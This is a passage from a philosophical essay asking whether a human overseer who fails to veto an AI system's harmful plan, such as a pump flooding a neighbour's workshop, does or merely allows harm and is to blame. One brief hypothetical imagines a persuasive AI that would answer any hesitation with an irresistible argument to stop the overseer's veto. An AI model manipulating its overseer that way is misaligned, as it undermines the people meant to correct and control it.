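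Unruh adds a third button, which the person can press beforehand to disable the second. Ruth would do this if she switched off the veto window in the spring to spare herself difficult decisions. If people should undo their wrong decisions when they can, presumably they shouldn't make it impossible to undo them. But Unruh doesn't think the doctrine settles what to do about the second button, so it can't settle what to do about the third.

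Unruh proposes that the poisoner allows harm when she fails to warn the man. This is harder to justify than most ways of allowing harm, because people have special obligations to those they have wronged by putting them at risk. These obligations require her to save her own victim before strangers, but they don't permit her to kill anyone in the process. Hanna had rejected this explanation because it doesn't seem to cover harms that people have yet to do. He thinks, for example, that a violent sleepwalker ought to buy an expensive drug for her condition, even if the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. Unruh replies that people also have obligations to those they will foreseeably wrong, which is why someone prone to drunk driving ought to order a cab before going out.

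Ruth needs this extension because the pump hasn't started at 16:30. She may also have done nothing wrong in the spring. Unruh thinks blameless people can still have these obligations. Someone who put arsenic in the tea because the jar was mislabeled should still hurry back to the tea drinkers instead of saving strangers.

Persson thinks it is "repulsive moral self-indulgence" to care more about harms that are one's own doing than about equally bad harms that aren't. Unruh's explanation avoids this charge at least in part, because it starts from what the victim can claim. The neighbour can ask Ruth to put right a danger she created, but he can't ask that of Leo.

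Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, doubt that letting oneself kill is especially hard to justify. They describe doctors who start a machine that regularly gives a dying patient a drug, to which he turns out to be allergic. If the doctors leave the machine running, the allergy will kill him, and if they switch it off, his disease will kill him at about the same time. By leaving it running, they let themselves kill him. Yet they surely should leave it running if that would be even slightly better for him and he wants it. Like Ruth, the doctors have started a machine and could still stop it. But their patient has agreed and has almost nothing to lose, whereas nobody has asked Ruth's neighbour, who could lose his workshop.

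In one of Unruh's examples, a city council bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway years ago and now fails to replace them. The council lets itself do harm. A campaign group that had no part in the purchase but could have put pressure on the council merely allows harm. Leo is like the campaign group, and Ana's employer is like the council. Unruh says that a government can remain the same agent after its members change, so presumably a company can too. Ana herself had no part in switching on the pump, so she seems to allow the flood, but with less excuse than Leo, since she took a job that includes stopping such things. Unruh notes that a promise to help can make it harder to justify allowing harm. Accepting a job is a little like making a promise, although Ana made hers to the company and not to the neighbour.

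### Tool, delegate or threat

Hanna's poison does what the poisoner meant it to do, but Ruth never chose to flood anyone. The AI worked out the plan months after she switched it on, so it isn't obvious that the flood would be her doing even if she hadn't had a chance to stop it.

If the AI is Ruth's tool, its movements count as hers, as a car's movements count as the driver's. That puts her in a worse position than the poisoner. Woollard argues that our reasons not to kill now are stronger than our reasons not to let ourselves kill, because what we do now reflects what we are now deciding. A past poisoning or an oncoming spasm doesn't reflect a present decision, and we can only limit its effects. But at 16:30 Ruth is deciding whether to flood the workshop, so if the pump is her tool, her silence looks like harm she is doing now. Ana would then be like a hired driver, who runs people over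 if she fails to brake, just as an owner would. Leo would be like a passenger who could reach the handbrake.

Another possibility is that the AI is a delegate. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, observes that autonomous systems are like tools in some respects and like intelligent agents in others, and argues that responsibility for the harm they cause traces back to the people who decided to delegate to them. These include the person who hands over the task on the spot and the people who designed and approved the system for it. In one of her examples, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car that is slow to detect a child because of tree shadows. The car asks her to take over, but too late for her to do so, and it injures the child. On Porter's view, the injury is still attributable to Jacinta because she was one of the people who delegated.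 Whether she is also to blame depends on how carefully she and the others made that decision, and on whether its purpose justified the risk.

On this view, Ruth made her main contribution when she delegated the task in the spring, and at 16:30 she declined to take it back. Ana's employer delegated her task, though Ana might be said to renew the delegation at the start of each shift. Leo delegated nothing. One difficulty for this view is that delegation usually involves two agents. If Ruth's human assistant starts the pump, he floods the workshop and she lets him. If the AI starts it and isn't an agent, she isn't letting anyone flood the workshop.

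Sven Nyholm, whose work Woollard discusses, thinks we should see machines that people can adjust and switch off as collaborating with people under their supervision, not as acting on their own. An overseer's veto seems to be the kind of power he has in mind. But Leo can switch off the pump too, and he isn't collaborating with it, so the ability to stop a machine can't be enough for collaboration. The person presumably also needs the authority to tell it what to do.

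Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard also discusses, place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters than to human agents. They argue that acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, that these require consciousness, and that machines will lack consciousness at least for the immediate future. If they are right, the pump is more like the river than like an assistant, and Leo merely allows the flood. Their view helps Ruth less than it helps Leo, because they also say that building a machine to kill someone is hardly less wrong than killing that person yourself.

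Ruth didn't build anything in order to flood her neighbour. She is more like someone who lights a fire without knowing where it will spread. Persson and Savulescu remark that if you light a bushfire that kills someone several days later, it sounds wrong to say that you killed him, although you caused the fire to kill him. It sounds just as strange to say that Ruth flooded the workshop in the spring. But unlike most people who light fires, Ruth had half an hour's notice of what would happen and a button to stop it.

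### Conventions that nobody has settled

Woollard thinks there may be no single correct description yet. Her discussion of driverless cars has two halves because, on her view, the doctrine protects people in two ways. It stops others from interfering with what belongs to them and from requiring them to put it at everyone's service. A laptop is hardly mine if anyone may use it at any time, or if I have to type up strangers' work on it whenever they would gain more than I would lose.

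The neighbour's workshop belongs to him whether a person or a machine floods it, so he needs protection against interference either way. But that protection is normally against other people, since rain doesn't violate anyone's rights. Woollard sees two ways to extend it to cover interference by machines. We could settle which person counts as doing what the machine does, or we could treat the machine itself as an agent, even if it isn't one.

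In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard rejects leaving machines out of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. She adapts a case from Frances Kamm in which a self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. It seems clear that the car should stop, just as a human driver should. The simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

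Both extensions protect the neighbour, but they have different results for the people who could have stopped the pump. If the pump's behaviour has to count as some person's, a convention must pick that person, who could be Ruth as the owner, Ana as the engineer on duty, Ana's company or even the manufacturer. The person it picks might then count as doing harm while asleep. If the pump itself counts as the agent, the pump does the harm, and Ruth, Ana and Leo may all have merely failed to stop it.

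Woollard thinks some conventions would be worse than others, because they would have bad consequences or stretch our concept of action too far. She suspects that we already rely on a convention when we say that a driver who freezes at the wheel has run someone over, and that we are too used to it to notice. She thinks that once such a convention exists, the constraint against doing harm really does apply. The answer for driverless cars will also depend on which kinds people build and what owners must accept before using them on the road.

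If the pump floods the workshop this year, there may not yet be an answer to whether Ruth flooded it or merely allowed it to flood. That would frustrate the neighbour, though he can complain that somebody should have stopped the pump without having to settle that question.

The second half of Woollard's discussion concerns the permission to allow harm. Geoff Keeling imagined a driverless car that sees a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. It can brake and let him hit the crowd, killing people, or drive into him, killing him and saving them. Keeling thought it too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible and asks who would bear the demand if the car is empty. A human driver can say that her body is her own, but if the car is empty, only the motorcyclist's body is at stake. Programming a car to do something also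 usually takes no more effort than programming it not to. So a society could require driverless cars to prevent deaths whenever they can, as a condition of letting them on the road.

The same reasoning affects case C, in which the AI announces that it will leave the floodgate open. Ana could say it was too much to ask if she had to wade through the storm to shut the gate, but she only has to tap a screen, and the AI can shut it without endangering anyone. Shutting the gate uses the company's property, but Woollard thinks people have much less freedom to withhold their property than their bodies, and that the freedom to withhold property depends more on convention. So even if Ana and the company merely allow the flood in C, that gives them less of an excuse than it would give someone standing on the riverbank.

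The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's distinction between two kinds of reasons against doing harm. Victim-focused reasons concern the victim's moral status, which a machine can violate just as a human can. Agent-focused reasons concern the agent's own point of view, and may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. If the reason not to flood the workshop is victim-focused, engineers should build the pump system to respect it, regardless of who oversees the system. If it is agent-focused, the pump has no such reason, but Ruth may have one, and it matters a great deal whether the pump's behaviour is hers. The agent-focused reasons are the ones open to Persson's complaint about self-indulgence.

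### Calling off a good deed

An overseer's veto can also lead to harm. Suppose the river is rising towards the neighbour's workshop. At 16:30 the AI announces that it will start pumping the water safely away at 17:00, using the pump owner's diesel. The overseer vetoes the plan because she wants to save the diesel, and the workshop floods.

McMahan's client, who phones to stop his accountant's mistaken donation, is in a similar position. The accountant has full power of attorney, so he acts for the client, much as the AI acts for the pump's owner.

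McMahan's rule about the firefighter's net explains why the client seems only to let the villagers die. The rule is that someone who withdraws aid merely allows the harm if she provided the aid and it either still needs something from her or isn't working yet. The client meets both conditions, because the money is his and it hasn't been sent.

Ruth passes too, because the pump and the diesel are hers and the pumping hasn't started. If she lets it start and switches it off an hour later, she still passes, because the pump is burning her diesel. She would not pass if the AI had already put up a free-standing barrier around the workshop and she removed it during the flood. But a veto comes before the action, so the aid can't yet be working. On McMahan's account, then, an overseer who vetoes help that is hers to give merely allows the harm, however much good the help would have done.

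Ana provided nothing herself, but McMahan accepts that one person can act for another, as when a doctor disconnects a patient from someone who asks to be disconnected. If the company leaves such decisions to Ana, she keeps the diesel on its behalf when she vetoes the pumping. If the company wants to help and she vetoes the pumping out of spite, she does the harm, like the enemy who takes away the firefighter's net. Leo isn't acting for anyone, so he also does the harm if he presses the stop button.

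Ruth's connection with the pump therefore makes her silence about a harmful plan harder to justify than Leo's, but her veto of a helpful plan easier to justify than his.

Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan lets moral judgements decide what counts as allowing. For him, aid can need something more from its provider even if she has nothing left to do, as long as it uses resources that properly belong to her. They suspect that he classes withdrawing such aid as letting die because it is permissible. McMahan accepts that a man lets his fish die if he bred them and then takes them out of his aquarium. Persson and Savulescu argue that if a fish from the sea had slipped in among them, McMahan would have to say that the man lets all the fish die except that one, which he kills.

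On their own view, to let something happen is to decide not to make a change that would prevent it. A veto makes a change, so Ruth causes the workshop to flood, even though the river floods it. They don't conclude that she acts wrongly, since they don't think killing is harder to justify than letting die. They also find it strange that on McMahan's account a person can let the victim die by withdrawing aid and let him live by leaving it in place, since surely one of the two must be more than letting.

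McMahan's defenders could answer that if the AI acts for Ruth, her silence is a way of helping and not just of letting, so her veto is simply a refusal to help. Bennett has an example that supports this. Henry feels a spasm coming on that would make his hand hit a button and set off an alarm, and he holds his hand still. The alarm would have sounded if he had been unconscious, so by the absence test he keeps it silent, but it seems more natural to say that he just refrains from setting it off. If the AI's movements are Ruth's, then stopping them is like holding her own hand still, and we can reach McMahan's verdict without asking who owns the diesel. If the AI is more like a volunteer who has borrowed her pump, she is stopping someone else's rescue, and we have to ask about ownership again.

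Other philosophers put such cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and he thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm unless the resources belong to someone else. So he would judge Ruth and Leo as McMahan does. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm, and they think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm. On their view, Ruth would need a better reason to veto the pumping than to ignore a request for help.

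That result could discourage people from letting an AI be generous on their behalf. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* raises a similar worry about automated donations. If the client's phone call were a killing, cancelling a regular donation would be much more serious than never having set one up. Likewise, Ruth might be wise to tell her system never to offer help.

But even on McMahan's account, Ruth may have a reason to be careful about such offers. Suppose the system also sends its announcement to the neighbour, who relies on it and turns away a friend with a pump of his own. Ruth vetoes the plan at 16:55, too late to call the friend back. She has withdrawn only her own help, but the neighbour now needs it because of her system's message. As Persson and Savulescu read McMahan, he would still count the withdrawal itself as allowing harm, even though it can make an earlier act count as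 doing harm. Like Hanna's poisoner, Ruth would then be letting something she set in motion earlier become a harm she has done.

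## Is the overseer less to blame for staying silent than for approving?

The neighbour may not care whether Ana flooded his workshop or allowed it to flood, but he wants to know whether she is to blame. Cases A and B1 are the best test of whether silence makes her less to blame, because they differ so little. In both, Ana knows at 16:30 what the pump will do to the workshop, wants the stores saved, could easily keep the workshop dry and gets the result she hoped for. In A she taps "approve", and in B1 she leaves her phone alone. If approving a harm is worse in itself than staying silent about it, she should be more to blame in A.

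### Smith and Jones

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, compared two men who would each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin died. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push him under if necessary, and the boy drowns without his help. Rachels thinks neither man behaved better. If letting someone die were less bad in itself than killing, "I only let him die" should count for something in Jones's defence, and Rachels thinks it counts for nothing. By the same reasoning, Ana is as much to blame in B1 as in A.

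Rachels also explains why killing still seems worse than letting die. Most killings people hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors with humane motives. Silence from an overseer may seem innocent for a similar reason. Most overseers who don't answer a message are busy, asleep or unaware of it, so silence seems innocent even in the rare case where an overseer has read the message and likes the plan.

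He also thought the distinction led doctors to decide on irrelevant grounds. Some babies with Down's syndrome were born with a blocked intestine that a simple operation could clear. Parents and doctors sometimes chose not to operate, and the baby died, while a baby with Down's syndrome and a healthy intestine lived, although the intestine was never the real issue. A default setting could have the same effect on an engineer who would never approve flooding a neighbour but feels free to let a flood go ahead. Whether the workshop flooded would then depend on which design the company had installed rather than on whether the plan was good.

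Scott Hill denies that Smith and Jones are a fair comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could not merely let him die. Hill adds a man who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him, and judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones. Ana's cases have the same mismatch. In A only her approval will start the pump, but in B1 she could either wait for 17:00 or tap "approve" at 16:31. If Hill's reasoning carries over, she would be most to blame for tapping "approve" when silence would have been enough, which is hard to believe. Some people would think better of her for it, because nobody would have to guess what she had wanted.

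Frances Kamm also doubts that Smith and Jones are equally bad. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life. A similar but milder question is whether Ana should pay more towards repairing the workshop in A than in B1. Many people would probably charge her the same in both cases, though a small difference is easy to miss when so little is at stake.

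Even if Ana is equally to blame in A and B1, approving could still be worse than staying silent in other cases. Shelly Kagan points out that different matched pairs give different results. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* makes the point with another version of the two boulders, where driving past is permissible and pushing isn't. A single pair can't settle the question, because the boulder case suggests that the distinction matters and the Smith and Jones case suggests that it doesn't.

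Kagan traces the trouble to the assumption that a factor which makes a moral difference in one case makes the same difference in every case, as if we judged an act by adding up separate scores. He sees no reason why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply, a difference could be large in one case and vanish in another. Richard Trammell similarly argued that someone who can't tell two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice hasn't shown that they are the same wine. In the story of Smith and Jones, murderous greed may likewise hide a difference between doing and allowing. Ana only wants to save some stores, so her cases are probably a fairer test than theirs.

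Quinn replies that Rachels has misunderstood the doctrine. The doctrine concerns how much justification a harm needs, whereas blame for an unjustified harm depends mostly on the person's motive and how much harm she expected. In his example, the police may enter people's homes for reasons that wouldn't entitle an ordinary citizen to do so, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. So Smith and Jones can be equally wicked even if justifying what Smith did would take a stronger reason.

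The difference in blame between approving and staying silent therefore depends on how good Ana's reasons are. If the stores hold garden furniture that the company could replace in a week, she is not justified in letting a workshop flood, and she is equally to blame in A and B1. If they hold medicine that patients need that night, she may well be justified in both. In between, her reason may be good enough to justify letting the pump run but not starting it, in which case she is to blame in A but not at all in B1.

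Quinn couldn't excuse Ana this way in B1, because on his account the pump acts for an overseer who wants it to run, so she does the harm in both cases. On Foot's account B1 is a case of allowing, so Ana could use the excuse. Quinn could excuse her this way in B2, where she would be glad if a colleague stopped the pump. But she stays silent in B2 to avoid an awkward conversation with her manager, which is a poor reason for letting a workshop flood.

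Samuel Scheffler argues that blaming people at all requires some distinction between what they do and what they merely allow. To hold herself to a moral requirement, a person has to regulate her own conduct, and regulating conduct is something she does. But Scheffler doesn't choose between accounts of the distinction, so his argument can't settle whether Ana's silence counts as doing or allowing.

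### What an overseer is there to do

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses "omission" so broadly that we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. Nobody blames us for that. To blame someone for an omission, we usually need to show that she ought to have acted, and a job can create that obligation.

The usual legal example is *Rex v Pittwood*. In July 1902 a gatekeeper on a railway near Glastonbury opened a gate to let a cart cross the line, forgot to shut it and went to lunch. About ten minutes later a train hit a hay cart on the crossing and killed a man. The court found the gatekeeper guilty of manslaughter because he owed the people crossing the line a duty to keep the gate shut, even though his contract was with the railway. Ana's agreement is also with her employer, and she could owe a duty to the neighbour in the same way.

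The court called the gatekeeper's failure a misfeasance, which means doing something wrongly as opposed to not doing it. That fits the idea that an actor who doesn't show up spoils the play rather than letting it be spoiled. But the gatekeeper had also opened the gate himself. Ruth is like him because she bought and switched on the pump she oversees, while Ana is like him only in having the job.

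A company can't pass such a duty on to its software. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a role's tasks from its moral and legal duties, and hold that an AI system can have only tasks. So even if the pump system has the task of keeping the neighbours dry, the duty to do so belongs to people. The company can leave it unclear which people have that duty, though. If Ana's instructions mention only the stores, she might assume that somebody else is looking after the neighbours. But vetoing the plan takes one tap, so she would still need a reason not to.

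### Forgetting to veto, and never seeing the message

An overseer can also fail to veto without choosing to. Suppose Ana reads the message at 16:31, intends to veto the plan after a phone call, and forgets. In B3 she never sees the message. Whether she is to blame in these cases depends partly on what blame is based on. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, contrast theories on which people are responsible for what reveals their values with theories on which responsibility depends on whether they knew enough and had enough control. If blame is based on values, Ana's silence in B1 is evidence of hers, but a forgotten veto is little evidence unless she forgets because she doesn't care about the neighbour.

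If blame depends on knowledge and control, it can be argued that hardly anyone is to blame for an unwitting omission. Ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for it. Presumably they are to blame for it only if it resulted from something they did or failed to do earlier, knowing it might leave them ignorant. People rarely know this. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy argue along these lines, and Gideon Rosen similarly concludes that we are rarely justified in blaming people for wrongs they commit in ignorance. Common opinion is very different. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* points out that people do blame someone who leaves a dog trapped in a hot car without realising it.

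Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, thinks such a radical conclusion is itself a reason to doubt the argument. In his example, his wife rings as he leaves the office to say they are out of milk, and he promises to buy some on the way home. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing and drives past the shop. He did nothing wrong beforehand, since it was reasonable to rely on his memory and setting an alarm for such a small errand would have been almost compulsive. Clarke thinks his wife could still fairly blame him.

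Clarke proposes that a morally responsible adult is to blame for an unwitting omission if she was free to do what she ought to have done, and if her lack of awareness fell below a standard that applies to her, given her abilities and her situation. He seems to meet this condition when he forgets the milk, because he nearly always remembers such errands and nothing dramatic happened on the road to distract him. Ana's forgotten veto seems to meet it too, because a neighbour's workshop is harder to forget than milk and a phone call is a small distraction. If a fire had broken out in the stores at 16:35, it would be much easier to excuse her.

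B3 is harder to judge without knowing why Ana missed the message. Zimmerman imagines a shopper, Sam, who walks past a department store, not knowing that he would have won a prize as its millionth customer. Sam's wife can't fairly blame him, Zimmerman thinks, because blame requires awareness. Clarke replies that Sam had no reason to notice anything. In Clarke's version, Sam has read in the morning paper that a mannequin in the window will raise its hand when the store is one customer short of a million. He walks past the raised hand without making the connection, and his wife might then have a complaint. Ana is like Zimmerman's Sam if the system sent its message to an address that nobody had told her to check, but more like Clarke's if her phone played the alarm that the company reserves for flooding and she ignored it as a wrong number.

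An overseer can also approve a plan unwittingly, by tapping the button without reading. Clarke discusses H. L. A. Hart's example of a workman who throws slates off a roof into a busy street without checking whether anyone is below. Like him, an overseer who approves a plan unread is about to do something and has an obvious occasion to ask what it will do. In B3 nothing prompts Ana to ask, unless the message itself does. This difference is a reason to blame an overseer more readily for approving a plan unread than for leaving a message unread, and it doesn't depend on doing harm being worse than allowing it.

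Some philosophers doubt that a person's abilities matter as much as Clarke thinks. Fernando Rudy-Hiller has argued that being able to avoid a slip isn't enough to make it reasonable to expect someone to avoid it. *Vigilance and Control* starts instead from the limits of human attention. It locates the fault in a lack of appropriate vigilance, meaning the amount others can reasonably demand of creatures with minds like ours. On that view, much depends on Ana's workload. If she receives three proposals a week, she should notice the one that will flood a workshop, but if she receives three hundred a day, nobody can reasonably demand that she catch every bad one.

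Ana may also have read the message and been wrong about her duty. Suppose her manager assured her that another team rejects any plan that would damage a neighbour's property, and she had good reason to believe him. Rosen holds that it is unfair to blame someone for doing what she blamelessly believes she has no compelling moral reason to avoid. Clarke answers that her silence can still be wrong, since being mistaken about an obligation doesn't remove it. But believing her manager wasn't substandard, so she wouldn't be blameworthy under Clarke's condition either.

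### A veto that would not have worked

Suppose that in B1 the veto button had stopped working a week earlier and nobody had noticed. Ana reads the message, wants the pumping and stays silent, as before, but pressing the button would have had no effect.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a similar case. John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save the child, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him if he had jumped in. Fischer thinks John is responsible for deciding not to try and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Likewise, the neighbour can blame Ana for being content to see his workshop flooded, but he can't blame her for not preventing the flood. If testing the button was part of her job, he can also blame her for not testing it.

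Unlike silence, approval can be blameworthy even when the overseer couldn't have prevented the outcome. In *Responsibility for Omissions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) hold that people can be responsible for actions and consequences that were inevitable. For example, Franz is to blame for torturing his prisoner to death even though Hans would otherwise have done it. In the same way, if Ana approves the pumping at 16:31, she can't excuse herself by showing that the veto button was dead and the pump would have started at 17:00 anyway. Alison McIntyre's dissertation, *Omissions and Other Acts* (1985), argues more generally that a person may be responsible for an act she couldn't have refrained from, but is responsible for omitting an act only if she could have performed it.

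McIntyre later described a forest ranger who complicates this principle. The ranger decides against trying to stop a forest fire by starting a smaller one in its path. If his fuel tank has leaked and his matches are wet, he isn't to blame for failing to stop the fire. In another version his equipment works, but a neurologist monitoring his thoughts would have made him decide against acting if he had seriously considered it. The neurologist never has to intervene, and the ranger does seem to be to blame, although he still couldn't have stopped the fire. McIntyre and Clarke explain the difference by whether he would have succeeded if he had decided to act and tried.

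A persuasive AI system could play the neurologist's part. Suppose the pump system would have answered any sign of hesitation from Ana with an argument she couldn't resist. She never hesitates, so it never sends the argument. By McIntyre's and Clarke's test, she is to blame for not stopping the flood, because the button worked and she would have stopped the pump if she had decided to.

*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* questions whether anyone can draw this line. Its "No Principled Difference" argument starts from the case of the sharks. If John isn't responsible there, he isn't responsible if the sharks are in a pen that someone would have opened as soon as he jumped in. And if he isn't responsible then, it is hard to see why he would be if an irresistible urge would have kept him out of the water. The pump case can be varied in the same gradual way. The veto button may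 be dead, a manager may be ready to disconnect it when Ana touches it, or he may be ready to phone her and talk her out of using it. Ana seems not to be to blame for the flood if the button is dead, but to be to blame if only a phone call would have stopped her. The case where the manager would disconnect the button falls between these two and is harder to judge.

Fischer's solution depends on the kind of control that responsibility requires. A driver who steers right controls that turn, even if a fault in the car would have sent it right whatever she did. Fischer calls this guidance control. A person has it over an omission only if her failure to act comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons and the outcome is sensitive to how she moves. To test for it, we hold fixed how she actually reached her decision and the actual conditions around her, and leave out interventions that never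 took place. Ana then lacks control if the button is dead and has it if the manager would only have rung her. The manager with his hand on the cable is still a problem, because we have to decide whether his presence is one of the actual conditions or part of an intervention that never happened. In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, Clarke objects that Fischer and Ravizza accept conflicts with clear judgements about particular cases in order to have a systematic theory.

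Real vetoes mostly fail in less dramatic ways. A programmer who is looking at the screen has enough time to use Devin's thirty-second veto window, but one who is in the kitchen will miss it. A veto button behind several menus works for someone who has used it before, but a new user may not find it in time. Clarke argues that he could still have bought the milk after forgetting about it. If he is right, missing a message doesn't in itself remove the ability to veto. In B3, Ana lacks knowledge but can stop the pump. If the veto window lasted only one second, she would have been unable to prevent the flood, even if she read the message afterwards.

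### Two overseers

Suppose Ana shares her shift with Ben, and either of them can stop the pump. Both read the message and stay silent. Each could have kept the workshop dry, so neither can use the other's silence as an excuse. But suppose a veto takes effect only if both enter it. Now Ana can claim that her veto would have achieved nothing because Ben didn't enter his, and Ben can claim the same about her. If both excuses are valid, nobody is to blame for a flood that they could have prevented by doing their jobs.

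The philosopher Carolina Sartorio discussed a case with this structure. Two workers in separate rooms of a chemical plant must press their buttons at the same moment to prevent an explosion, and each decides to keep reading a magazine instead. Sartorio thinks both are responsible for the explosion, although neither worker's omission caused it by itself. If one button had been stuck, the other worker's failure to press hers would have contributed nothing, and the same should be true when the first button goes unpressed because its worker is reading. Their failure to both press caused the explosion, and each worker is responsible for her share in that failure.

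Porter and colleagues recommend a test of causation that gives a different answer. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Ana's silence and the system's plan are together enough to start the pump, whatever Ben does, and the plan alone wouldn't be enough. So her silence is a cause of the flood, and by the same reasoning so is Ben's. Her silence would also count as a cause if Ben's button had been stuck, so the test can't explain why she seems less to blame in that case.

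Whichever view of causation is right, Ana can't cite Ben as an excuse the way John could cite the sharks. Ben had the same duty to veto the plan, and his failure doesn't justify hers. Her position changes if she has just heard Ben refuse, because she then knows that her veto would be useless. But she could still ring the neighbour and tell him to move his tools.

### When the brain casts the veto

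In 2017 engineers at Boston University and MIT built a robot that a person can veto without pressing anything. The person wears a cap that records the brain's electrical activity and watches the robot choose between two targets. When people notice a mistake, their brains involuntarily produce a signal called an error-related potential. If the software detects this signal as the robot reaches, the robot switches to the other target. Otherwise it continues, so this is a default-proceed design.

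Suppose the robot reaches for the wrong target, the software detects no error-related potential in the person watching, and the robot breaks something valuable. It would be odd to blame her for not producing the signal, since she couldn't have produced it at will. Clarke distinguishes looking and asking, which are actions, from seeing and realising, which aren't. He thinks nobody can have an obligation to remember something, because remembering isn't an action either. The person watching the robot can therefore have a duty to keep her eyes on it, and can be to blame for looking away, but she can't have a duty to have an error-related potential.

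The signal also fails Fischer's test, because it depends on whether she registers a mistake, not on her reasons for wanting the robot to stop. If the pump system used such a signal, Ana might calmly expect the flood, think it wrong, and produce nothing the software could detect. Or she might want the pump to run but stop it by being startled. If she also had an ordinary button and time to use it, her failure to press it would be an omission. Without one, she is more like a smoke detector, and the people to question when the software misses something are those who decided to rely on it.

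### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because a human operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The worry has become more pressing since 2018, as prosecutors have charged people who were supervising automated cars.

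A company can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone by using a default-proceed design. If the system announces its plans and provides a veto, every harmful action comes with a record that an overseer was notified and didn't object. The record looks the same whether Ana wanted the pump to run, forgot about it or was working through three hundred messages. An opt-in design at least records something she did, although her approval of the three-hundredth request may be no better informed than silence.

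One reply to Elish is that blaming Ana doesn't stop us from blaming others too. Porter and colleagues hold that everyone whose conduct helped cause an outcome is causally responsible for it, however many others also contributed, and that institutions as well as individuals can be morally responsible. They leave out the AI system because it can't choose not to act as it does. Their framework is meant to expose both when some people are given too much responsibility and when others evade it.

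Porter argued earlier that responsibility for harm by autonomous systems traces back to those who delegated to them, which makes the people who set the system up relevant here. If a manager gave overseers a one-second veto window, he presumably knew how little anyone can read in a second. Zimmerman and Levy think blame for ignorance has to trace back to a knowing choice. That requirement protects an overseer who missed a message, but it gives little protection to the manager who left her too little time to read it.

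Tracing blame to earlier choices can also lead back to the overseer. A programmer who switches off approval requests to avoid interruptions can't complain later that the agent never asked her. And Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Common Sense*, defends many ordinary judgements of blame against the view that blame for unwitting wrongs must always trace back to something else. So Ana may be partly to blame for missing a message she could easily have noticed, even if someone else chose a bad design.

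Elish could answer that sharing blame is easier in theory than after an accident. The log records the minute Ana opened the message, but probably not who set the length of the veto window, who decided how many proposals one engineer should handle, or whether anyone objected at the time. To share the blame fairly, a company would have to record those decisions too.

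## Does silence make the decision the overseer's own?

Ana may well be to blame for the flood if she forgets to veto the plan, but she hasn't decided to flood the workshop. If she decided anything, she decided to keep it dry. A decision can also be her own without anyone having reason to blame her for it, as when she thinks the plan through and rightly lets the pump run to save medicine that patients need that night.

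People can care whose decision it was even when the decision was right. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, imagines an AI that reaches the same conclusions as expert judges and doctors. She thinks that even if everyone knew whom to hold accountable for mistakes, a defendant facing life in prison would still deserve a judge who understands what the sentence will mean for him and makes the judgement her own. A judge who only reports what the AI concluded hasn't done that. Susienka's argument depends on the special duties that judges and doctors have to particular people, and a flooded workshop is a much smaller matter than a life sentence. Still, the neighbour could reasonably ask who decided that his workshop should flood, and telling him that nobody stopped it wouldn't answer his question.

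### The chairman's question

Philosophers have studied silence as a form of consent mainly because of a problem in politics. If people have to obey their government because they agreed to, most must have agreed without saying so, since hardly anyone has ever been asked. A person consents tacitly by remaining silent where others understand silence to express consent.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) describes a chairman, Jones, who announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. Jones asks if there are any objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Jones gains a right to move the meeting, and the members are obliged to attend.

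Simmons gives five conditions for taking silence as consent. The silent person must be awake and aware that the situation calls for her consent. She must have a definite and reasonable time in which to object, and know how to do it. She must know when that time ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy. The consequences of objecting must not be too bad for her. Jones's board would fail the fourth condition if members could object only by performing a perfect back handspring. It would fail the fifth if Jones, also the local magistrate, dismissed and imprisoned anyone who objected.

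The table applies these conditions to the three versions of Ana's silence, assuming she knows that the pump will start unless she vetoes it. The last column applies them to a programmer whose coding agent sends her forty plans a day and gives her thirty seconds to object to each.

| Condition | B1: wants the pumping | B2: would welcome someone else's veto | B3: never sees the message | Thirty seconds, forty plans a day |
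|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and aware | yes | yes | no | only while she is watching |
| Reasonable time to object | yes | yes | yes, but she doesn't know it | for a simple plan |
| Knows when the time ends | yes | yes | no | if she knows the setting |
| Objecting is easy | yes | yes | yes | one click, once she has read the plan |
| Objecting isn't very costly | yes | yes, though it is awkward | yes | usually |

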